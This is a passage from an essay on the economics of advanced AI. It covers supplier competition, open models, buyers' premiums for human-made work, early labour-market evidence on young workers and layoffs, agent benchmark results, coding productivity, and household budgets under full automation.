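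Competition between suppliers is the best reply to these worries. If several companies offer equally good agents, none of them can charge much more than its costs, and a customer who dislikes how one agent behaves can choose another. AI companies copy one another quickly, which suggests that several could offer equally good agents.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also protect people. Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and Shimabukuro reports that it is small enough to run on a personal computer. A company cannot raise the price of a copy people already have, so the most it can charge them for its best model is what the improvement over the free one is worth to them. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports the idea but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust with it.

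An open model does not come with the compute to run a million copies of it. It may also be slightly out of date, and Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". A model that is two months behind could still teach someone Spanish well, but it might not be enough to compete with a seller who has the latest one. Competition between suppliers lowers the designer's costs, but it lowers costs just as much for everyone who wants to copy her lamp.

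Zuckerberg also writes that the balance could fail, because an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He wants Meta and other companies to prevent this by devoting the large majority of their compute to people's own goals. They would then have to limit the compute they use for self-improvement, which might be worth more to them than anything their customers could pay for. In an ordinary auction, a laboratory that wanted the compute for self-improvement could outbid the designer.

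## Goods and services that buyers want from a person

A rival with the same agent can copy the designer's lamp, so she needs to sell something no agent can offer. One possibility is a human-provided good, which is a good or service that buyers value more because a person made or performed it. A superintelligent firm could make a better lamp than hers for less money, but it could not make one that she designed herself.

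Buyers may want a person for three reasons. A person may do the work better, which protects human sellers until machines catch up. Buyers may want someone they can trust or hold legally responsible, which protects human sellers until people trust machines or lawmakers let a company answer for a machine's mistakes. Or buyers may want a person to have made the product or performed the service, a requirement no machine can meet.

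### From the therapist to the concert hall

Most human work mixes these reasons:

| | Quality | Trust or legal responsibility | Human origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Skill in listening and advising | A licence and a duty of confidentiality | Some clients want another person to understand them |
| Chess player | None, since computers play better | None | Nearly the whole appeal |
| Priest | Learning and good counsel | Authority from a church | Believers may hold that only a person can perform a rite |
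| Handmade bowl | Little | None | Most of the appeal |
| Judge | Legal skill and fairness | Authority from the state | Some people want a fellow citizen to judge them |
| Live concert | Musical skill | None | Much of the appeal |

Computers have long played chess better than any person, yet people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch bots, as Philip Trammell noted in his essay for Forethought. He argues that concerts are similar, because employing human performers is part of what it means to put one on.

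The judge's job depends mainly on law. In a June 2026 conversation with Alex Imas and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell called such legal barriers transitional. He expects that if AI could run a political system much more efficiently, societies that let it would probably outcompete the others. Voters could still insist on human judges, but buyers' preferences would not protect the job, because litigants don't hire their judge.

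The therapist is harder to classify. Imas discussed a similar case, in which AI has taken over all of a doctor's work except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. The doctor still has a job if patients would pay more to have a person do that part. Imas admits that for most occupations, nobody has collected data on whether customers would pay more for a person.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for a person is weak in emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which between 63 and 76% of people chose to discuss an emotional experience with an AI rather than a person. However, the person was a stranger, not a therapist or a friend.

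In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute chat with an AI or a person. Participants rated the AI above the human partner only if they had originally chosen the AI. But whatever their first choice, chatting with the AI made them more likely to want an AI next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% preferred an AI for future chats, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. It is therefore risky for workers to build a career on people's preference for human partners, since a short chat with an AI can weaken it.

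In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divided the remaining roles for people into temporary and lasting ones. Temporary roles remain because of slow adoption, implicit knowledge, law, and trust in people or a belief that they are better. Lasting roles rest on authentic human connection, human identity in sports and the arts, religious belief, and the oversight of AI. Oversight seems out of place among the lasting roles because societies want it for safety, and it is unclear how well a person could check the work of a superintelligent system.

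Restrepo doubts that even human connection is safe from AI competition. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and few parents would. His argument is persuasive wherever buyers want a result, such as a healthy child, and would give up human contact to get a better one. It is less persuasive for chess, because audiences already ignore programs that are stronger than any human, and more compute would only make those programs stronger. Still, AI with enough compute might create some other entertainment that chess fans prefer.

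### What people pay for human work

People often say they would pay more for human work. In a survey in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for human creative work. Experiments with real money are less encouraging.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written. They told half that an AI wrote it and let the rest believe an acclaimed novelist did. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But when readers had to give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a gap of 0.2 cents. They were also willing to do about the same amount of typing for it. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, offers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

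That experiment compared labels on a single story. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared products in a market with 1,025 participants. People designed small computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. An AI working alone gave the same agent a single instruction and could not test the result. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for about a minute instead of a plain version.

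In the first study, they offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Game developers, graphic designers and other professionals did slightly better than amateurs but also lost to the AI. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

Telling buyers who had designed each game did not help the human designers. Across all the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the humans' games when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

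Neither experiment tested a product made without any AI. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites a finding by Imas and Graelin Mandel that even slight AI involvement sharply lowers what people will pay for art. Every human designer in the games market used an AI coding agent, so buyers may have seen little human contribution to pay for.

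The best evidence that buyers pay more for human-made goods comes from art prints. *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Imas, reports that people bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many, compared with 21% more for an AI-made print. On the podcast two months later, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to bids for the AI prints. In both accounts, being the only copy raised bids more for human-made prints.

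In an older study described by Columbia Business School, people valued AI-labelled art 62% less than human-labelled art in one exercise. But they rated the human-labelled art as more valuable only when they saw both kinds side by side. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) tested labels on very short fiction with 254 readers and found no effect on average ratings, although readers assumed the human-labelled stories had taken much longer to write.

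Buyers pay more for some goods because a person made them, but nobody has shown that this premium is large or general. The paid experiments on stories and games involved cents and a few minutes of private entertainment. People might pay a larger premium for a wedding singer or a gift, because others can see what they chose.

### Imas's case that spending will move towards people

Imas expects the premium to grow as people become richer, so his argument does not require it to be large today. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. In research he cites, rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices account for about a quarter.

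He argues that if AI makes most goods cheap, people will again spend the savings elsewhere, this time on what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of the value. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. People also want what others cannot have, and that desire is hard to satisfy. In one of his experiments, participants offered about twice as much for a product after learning that some people, chosen at random, could not get it.

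Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar services. That is an upper limit on today's relational sector, because many customers of these services may want only the result, regardless of who or what provides it. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

Trammell agrees that this could happen and gives a formula that shows how. Suppose each person has K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-provided goods, and that their satisfaction is

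N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can ever give. It rises when someone invents new kinds of goods. Human-provided goods stay at L = 1 because the number of people does not grow. If prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit, human-provided goods receive this share of spending:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Human share if N stays at 2 | Human share if N rises with K |
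|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 85% | 9% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 5% |

In the middle column, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend their money on goods and services from other people. In the right-hand column, new inventions keep machine-made goods desirable.

Trammell thinks the right-hand column is more likely. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending on singers stayed close to zero. Superintelligent systems could invent new goods much faster.

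Human services also have to compete with machines for buyers' time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert by human musicians gives up whatever machines could offer that evening, so if the machine alternative becomes good enough, people might skip the concert even if it were free.

Imas replies that craftspeople lost out to factories when most households could afford only the basic product, and that richer households may choose differently. That is possible, but he relies on a comparison between rich and poor households today, which holds the range of goods fixed. Trammell points to research on the United States which found that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as new technology created more uses for capital.

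### How much spending would employ most adults

How large a share of spending people need depends on how rich the economy is. Suppose 60% of adults need jobs in human-provided goods and a decent living costs $40,000 a year. Suppose also that half of what buyers spend reaches workers as pay. That is roughly the proportion in American arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up 1.1% of gross domestic product and pay wages worth slightly less than 0.6%. The human share of consumer spending then has to be:

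| Average income per adult | If people spend all income | If owners invest half of all income |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 48% | 96% |
| $1 million | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| $10 million | 0.48% | 0.96% |

In a very rich economy, then, most people could earn a living for a long time even if Trammell is right that the human share will shrink towards zero. But this requires the cost of a decent living to stay at $40,000. If rents and other costs rose as fast as average income, the human share would have to stay at 48% however rich the economy became.

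Buyers also need money to pay for human services. Patel pointed out that people who sell services to one another still buy machine-made goods, and the machines' owners don't have to spend that money on human services. Suppose an owner spends $100 on concert tickets and $50 of it reaches the musicians. If they spend 30% of their pay on human-provided goods, and half of that reaches other workers, the next round of wages is $7.50. If this pattern continues, the original $100 produces only about $59 in wages, including the first $50. Without new spending from people with other income, wages from this trade shrink with each round.

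If a few people own nearly everything, they have to be the customers. Suppose that out of every 100 adults, one is an owner and 60 need work. If each worker gave the owner eight hours of personal attention a day, the owner would receive 480 hours of it every day. Owners could buy handmade furniture instead, which takes up less of their time, but they would need space to keep it.

Buyers may also prefer to invest their money rather than spend it. Patel noted that Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell added that people who always want more capital save more, so they may end up with most of the wealth. Imas answered that past industrialists eventually spent their fortunes on things like libraries, often to win admiration.

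The outlook is better if most people, not just a few owners, have some income from capital or public payments. A retired couple with a good dividend could pay for piano lessons, and the piano teacher could pay for a haircut. People could then earn more than a basic income by selling human-provided goods and services, though the basic income would have to come first.

### A few stars or many carers

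When buyers want a person, sellers don't have to compete with machines, but they can still lose customers to more famous people. If a million chess fans each pay $10 a year to watch the ten best players in the world, those players earn $1 million each and the champion of a small town earns nothing. Therapy supports more workers because each therapist can see only a limited number of clients. If a million people each see a therapist once a week, and a therapist can see 25 clients a week, they keep 40,000 therapists in work.

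Trammell warns that labour's share of income could stay up only because a few top entertainers earn so much, while typical pay shrinks to a tiny fraction of the economy. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. So the human premium may be strongest in the markets with the fewest jobs.

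Imas says that people do not need to be Picasso, as long as their involvement makes a product feel like someone made it for the buyer. This describes a tailor or a music teacher with a few dozen regular customers well. It fits less well with his evidence on exclusivity, which shows that the price of a human-made print fell when there were more copies. If millions of former office workers took up pottery, a handmade bowl would no longer be exclusive.

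Care work could employ many more people because a carer can attend to only a few people at once. But McGurk and Khachaturov point out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of this work, and that these workers may not receive a premium even if buyers are willing to pay one. They expect the main buyers of verified human work to be rich people and institutions that need someone to take responsibility, and they accept that this market may support few livelihoods.

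### Proving that a person made it

Buyers who want something made by a person have to be able to recognise it. In the games market, buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a game was designed by a person at 59% for AI-designed games and 58% for human-designed ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 pictures were human-made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

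People were also 22 percentage points more likely to believe a picture was human-made if they had named it as a favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it. A dishonest seller can therefore charge the premium for human work without employing a person to do it.

Such fraud hurts honest sellers too. Suppose buyers would pay $45 for a handmade bowl and $5 for a machine-made one, but think only half the bowls labeled "handmade" are genuine. They will pay about $25 for a bowl with that label. A potter who needs $30 a bowl stops selling, which leaves a larger share of fakes.

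Technical records such as Content Credentials could help. This system attaches a tamper-resistant history to a digital file, which can show how someone edited an image and whether they used AI. McGurk and Khachaturov note that such a record does not establish whether a person's judgment shaped the work. They want certificates that state who made the final decisions and who is responsible for them. Detecting AI use from the finished product is unreliable, and proving origin by filming people as they work would put them under surveillance.

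Buyers can more easily verify that a person is doing the work when it is performed live, though a therapist could still repeat an AI's advice from an earpiece. The simplest way to verify it is to know the maker. A potter whose neighbours watch her work doesn't need a certificate to sell to them, but without one she can sell only to people who know her or trust someone who does. To reach strangers, she would probably need a platform or certifying body, which could take much of the premium for human-made goods as its fee.

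## What jobs and small businesses show so far

Few people make a living as potters and concert pianists do, from buyers who want the work done by a person. Most do ordinary work, which their employers could give to a machine that did it as well for less. If AI is already displacing people, hiring, layoffs and pay should show signs of it. If individuals' abilities are growing as fast as automation, as Zuckerberg hopes they will, people who use AI should be producing more things that others want.

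### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of displacement comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed. Employment has changed as follows since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

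| | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is at 89% of its old level. That is 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%, but that figure is not comparable because that version adjusted for changes at each firm.

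Firms are hiring fewer of these young workers, but are not dismissing them more often than before. Young workers' employment has fallen mostly in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and has not fallen in the same way where people mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from long practice, which new graduates have little of.

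They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and other causes could explain some of it. Jobs exposed to AI held up much better than others early in the pandemic, so a later fall was likely. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. Reversing the pandemic gain accounts for 13 of those 30 points. The other 17 came after November 2022 and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

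Education is a more serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted may be less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. Also adjusting for remote work and interest rates leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. But these adjustments may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at much of what people learn at university.

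The ADP sample also has too many large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Young people are therefore probably finding it harder to get office jobs, but 19% is likely too high for the country as a whole.

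Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment data. They used a monthly government survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those in the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

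Both results could be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now manages a shop does not count as unemployed. The monthly survey also includes few people of any one age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate change.

### Few layoffs in the economy as a whole

Studies of all workers together mostly find little change. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a mostly stable labour market, whereas large-scale automation should have reduced the number of workers in the most exposed occupations. Yale still found no clear effect in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But this method could easily miss a problem that affects only new entrants. People aged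 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

Managers also report little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, so many may have known little about what it could do.

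Companies blame some layoffs on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with some 1.6 million layoffs a month nationwide for all reasons. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the ADP data suggest firms are adjusting in these ways. It could also be too high, because some companies may be using AI as an excuse. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

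AI is also creating jobs for now. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if earlier trends had continued. These jobs end when the buildings are finished.

A low layoff rate may not show that jobs are safe from AI, because the losses may come in the next recession. In Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman's economists point out that routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. New claims for unemployment benefit were at a record low in November 2026, but Goldman expects AI to displace more people after 2027, and up to 9% of workers during the transition. In this forecast, gradual improvements in technology lead to sudden job losses because of the business cycle, even without the competition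 between AI-run and human firms that Imas and colleagues describe.

People who lose their jobs to AI may suffer for a long time. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and over are worst affected. So experienced workers seem less likely to lose a job to AI, but may find it harder to recover if they do.

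### Labour's falling share of income

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of the value that American businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all national income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

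But labour's share was falling long before AI could have had any effect. Autor and Kausik's estimate of the decline's effect on wages covers 1954 to 2019. A continuing decline would produce a new low whether or not AI is now adding to it. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI.

Workers have not become poorer on average, either. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter. Output per hour rose by 2.4%, so most of the gain did not go to pay, but wages have not collapsed as they do in some models of full automation.

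### AI agents on paid projects

Employment figures show what firms have done, while the Remote Labor Index tests what they could do by giving AI agents real projects that clients once paid freelancers for. According to Epoch AI, the index has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis that took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000 in total. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports medians of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project.

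Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 6 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later Claude Fable 5 met it on 38, or 15.8%. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

The failures show how much work was left for professionals. One project was to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. Another project was to produce a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

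Clients would have to catch such problems, and they could not simply rely on another AI to do it. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Most attempts fail, so if it always spent that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The average project was worth about $600, so hiring a freelancer would still be cheaper overall. But $150 is less than the price of a typical project, so a client who knew which projects the agent could do could save money by paying for a single attempt. Freelancers who do those projects could lose much of their income long before agents can do most freelance work.

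Agents have done much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from professional jobs. In 2025 the best systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that many freelance projects require graphical software, such as 3D modelling programs, which agents still use poorly. They do better on tasks with clear instructions and a written answer. Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to the systems that firms can use now, and even the Remote Labor Index result will soon be out of date if progress continues at this speed.

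### More code, but no more downloads

Zuckerberg's claim is about what people can do with these systems. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random selection of their software developers an AI assistant that suggested code. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained the most. Random selection makes differences in ability an unlikely explanation, but the estimate is imprecise and the tools are now old.

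AI helped beginners most, yet firms in the ADP data are hiring fewer of them. A tool can make workers more productive without making employers want more of them. If each beginner does 26% more work but customers want only a little more software, a firm needs fewer beginners.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied newer tools and followed the work through to the users. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

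AI has increased developers' output more than it has increased the use of their software. Developers with AI started 50% more projects and released 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app stores, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

The study was observational, so developers may have adopted agents just when they were about to start something ambitious. Matching them with similar developers accounts for differences in their past work but not in their plans. This timing could make the effect on coding look too large, but it would not explain why so little of the extra code turned into releases.

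Demirer and colleagues think the reason is that people still do the other steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that having much more of one is of little use without the other. To see what 0.25 implies, let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. If both start at 1 and matter equally, then

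Releases = (0.5C^(−3) + 0.5H^(−3))^(−1/3)

| Coding (C) | Other work (H) | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In this example, raising coding by 180% adds 24% to releases, close to the 30% the researchers observed. Even a hundred times as much coding would add only 26%. Developers could gain far more from tools that helped with the rest of the work.

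But that would not bring them more users. If there were 30% more apps and the same total number of downloads, the average app would get 23% fewer downloads. People have limited time for apps, and other developers have the same tools. The designer faced the same problem once everyone could make her lamp. New apps might need longer to find an audience, or their quality might improve, but so far the gain in what individuals can make is much clearer than any gain in what they can sell.

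### Whether small firms are taking over

Zuckerberg also predicts smaller but more numerous companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Americans now file substantially more applications to start a business than before the pandemic. This fits the prediction, but people had other reasons to start businesses after the pandemic. Applications are also cheap to file, and they don't show whether the business opened, survived or earned its owner a living. The total includes consultants who filed after losing a job as well as successful founders.

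New small firms also matter for the dispute about young workers, because few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than ten employees. If start-ups were hiring the graduates large companies no longer hire, jobs would seem to disappear from the payroll data while unemployment stayed the same, which is roughly what the two studies found. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs. Such companies would support Zuckerberg's view about the size of firms, but they would offer few jobs to beginners.

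Small firms do not seem to be adopting AI faster than large ones. Goldman found that growth in AI use had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expected to be using it within six months. Small firms' hiring plans are more encouraging. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs because of AI, while smaller ones were more inclined to add technical jobs. Overall, the executives expected a small fall in employment. These were plans, and a small company that hires a technician today may not need one when AI agents improve.

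### What today's figures can say about superintelligence

All these figures come from an economy in which people still do work that AI cannot. In the software example, people are slow at the other steps, which limits what AI can add, but firms have a reason to pay them because those steps still need people. A superintelligent system could do those steps as well. Releases could then grow as fast as coding, as in the last row of the table, and an individual with an agent could produce far more than now. But anyone else's agent could then do the same work without that individual. Today's developers can't show which effect would matter more for incomes, because they have not yet faced both.

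Steady employment is also weak evidence about what happens later. The number of horses in English transport was still growing half a century after the railways arrived. In one economy that Korinek and Suh simulated, wages rose for most of the transition and then collapsed. The trouble young workers are having could also be temporary, as it was for many people whose jobs changed when offices adopted computers.

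Current data are more useful for checking the warning signs that particular models predict. Kording and Marinescu thought one sign would be a growing share of people in physical jobs, and had seen no such shift in 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data, the three least exposed groups of occupations, which include much manual work, cleaning and health care, had 43% of the jobs in November 2022. The changes since then imply that they now have about 48%. This is not quite the same measure, and older workers show no comparable change, but Kording and Marinescu's model associates this kind of shift with falling wages.

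Imas expected pay to fall before employment, but in the ADP data so far, young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen while their base pay has changed about as much as everyone else's. This may be because employers are reluctant to cut salaries. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, so total pay could already be falling in some of those jobs without showing up in the data.

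## What cheap production makes affordable and what stays scarce

When a household's pay falls, its real income still rises if its whole cost of living, including rent, falls by a larger percentage. Someone who earns $100 a day and needs $80 a day to live can afford 1.25 days of living for each day of work. If the wage falls to $20 and the cost of living to $10, each day of work covers two days of living. Low money wages alone therefore would not disprove Altman's and Musk's predictions of abundance.

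### How cheap a chair could get

Suppose a chair costs $100 today. The workshop spends $45 on wages, $50 on machines, timber and delivery, and $5 on energy. Full automation removes the $45 in wages. It also removes most of the $50, because the price of timber includes loggers' and drivers' pay, and the price of a saw includes the pay of the people who built it. If four fifths of the $50 pays for labor earlier in the supply chain, the remaining $10 pays for land, minerals and other raw materials. The chair then costs about $15, plus the energy the robots use. Energy also gets cheaper if robots build the power stations.

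In the best case, machines build more machines, production costs fall towards the cost of energy and materials, and competition keeps prices close to those costs. Legal advice or a maths lesson needs almost no materials, so it could cost little more than the electricity used to provide it. Nearly everyone could then afford things that only rich people have now, such as a private tutor or a doctor on call. A firm without rivals could charge much more than its costs, but even its prices might be lower than today's.

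However cheap food and other goods become, people whose labour is worthless and who own nothing cannot buy them unless somebody gives them money. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* against people who trust open markets to look after everyone.

### What limits the supply

More machines do not lower every price:

| What people buy | What limits the supply | Effect of more machines on the price |
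|---|---|---|
| Software, advice, chairs | Machines, energy and common materials | Falls towards the cost of energy and materials |
| A plot in a given place, food, electricity, copper | Land, energy or minerals | Rises if demand grows faster than supply |
| A live concert, care from a person | Human time | Depends on what else people could earn |
| The best view in town, a place at the top school | Other people who want the same thing | Rises as rivals get richer |

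Most purchases combine things that become cheap to produce with things that stay scarce. Robots might build a house for a tenth of today's price, but they can't add more land within a short walk of the beach. Suppose a town has 100 plots and its families spend a fifth of their income on land. If the average income rises tenfold, so does the price of a plot, because families are spending ten times as much on the same 100 plots. Families whose incomes rose with the average can still afford their plots, but a family whose income stayed the same can't.

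Human time can also become more expensive as machines improve. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. Suppose a worker makes 10 chairs a day and earns $100, and four musicians earn $100 each for a concert that takes them a day. Better tools then let the worker make 100 chairs a day and earn $1,000. The concert still takes four musicians a day, but they will leave for the chair factory unless they also earn $1,000 each. The labour in a chair still costs $10, but the labour in a concert now costs $4,000, up from $400. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, though it is fairly harmless, because a day's pay still buys a quarter of a concert.

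Baumol's cost disease raises musicians' pay only if other employers, such as a chair factory, want to hire them. Under full automation the factory might not, and if a chair-maker's wage fell to $10 a day, musicians might play for $40. People who lived on dividends could then hire human time cheaply, but the musicians would suffer. Human time would stay expensive only if rich audiences competed for it, as Imas expects them to.

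In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods. Their value depends on having more or better than others, so growth cannot provide them for everyone. He compared this to a crowd in which one person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does it. Superintelligence could create new games and clubs, but each game would still have only one champion and each club a limited membership.

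Mowshowitz would happily accept being a thousand times richer and never ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. That seems sensible for food, medicine and chairs, but he still might not get the house with the best view, because richer people could outbid him.

### A household budget after full automation

Consider a household that rents its home and spends $40,000 a year. Its money income stays the same after full automation, and machine-made goods become very cheap. The table gives two possible sets of prices, with each change as a multiple of today's price:

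| | Spending now | Price change if land and energy are plentiful | New cost | Price change if land and energy are scarce | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing: the building | $7,000 | × 0.1 | $700 | × 0.1 | $700 |
| Housing: the land | $7,000 | × 1 | $7,000 | × 5 | $35,000 |
| Food | $6,000 | × 0.5 | $3,000 | × 1.5 | $9,000 |
| Health care | $5,000 | × 0.2 | $1,000 | × 0.2 | $1,000 |
| Energy | $3,000 | × 0.5 | $1,500 | × 3 | $9,000 |
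| Manufactured goods and software | $6,000 | × 0.1 | $600 | × 0.1 | $600 |
| Services from people | $4,000 | × 1 | $4,000 | × 1 | $4,000 |
| Status goods | $2,000 | × 2 | $4,000 | × 5 | $10,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | | $21,800 | | $69,300 |

If land and energy are plentiful, the household can buy everything it bought before and have $18,200 left. Its income could fall to $21,800 before it had to give anything up. If the other prices in that column stayed the same, the rent on its land could rise 3.6-fold before the increase used up the $18,200.

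If land and energy are scarce, the same household is $29,300 short, even though its health care, clothes and software cost almost nothing. Giving up all status goods and all services provided by people would save only $14,000, so the household would also have to manage with about half as much land. People adapt to prices in this way, so the total of $69,300 overstates the harm, but the household is clearly poorer.

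A household that spends $18,000 on the building it lives in, health care, manufactured goods and software could save at most $18,000 on them, even if they became free. Land prices have no such cap, so a rise in land costs could exceed those savings.

A household that owned its land would need $34,300 in the scarce case, only slightly more than the $33,000 it spends now, and its plot would be worth much more.

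### When an AI firm can pay more than a household

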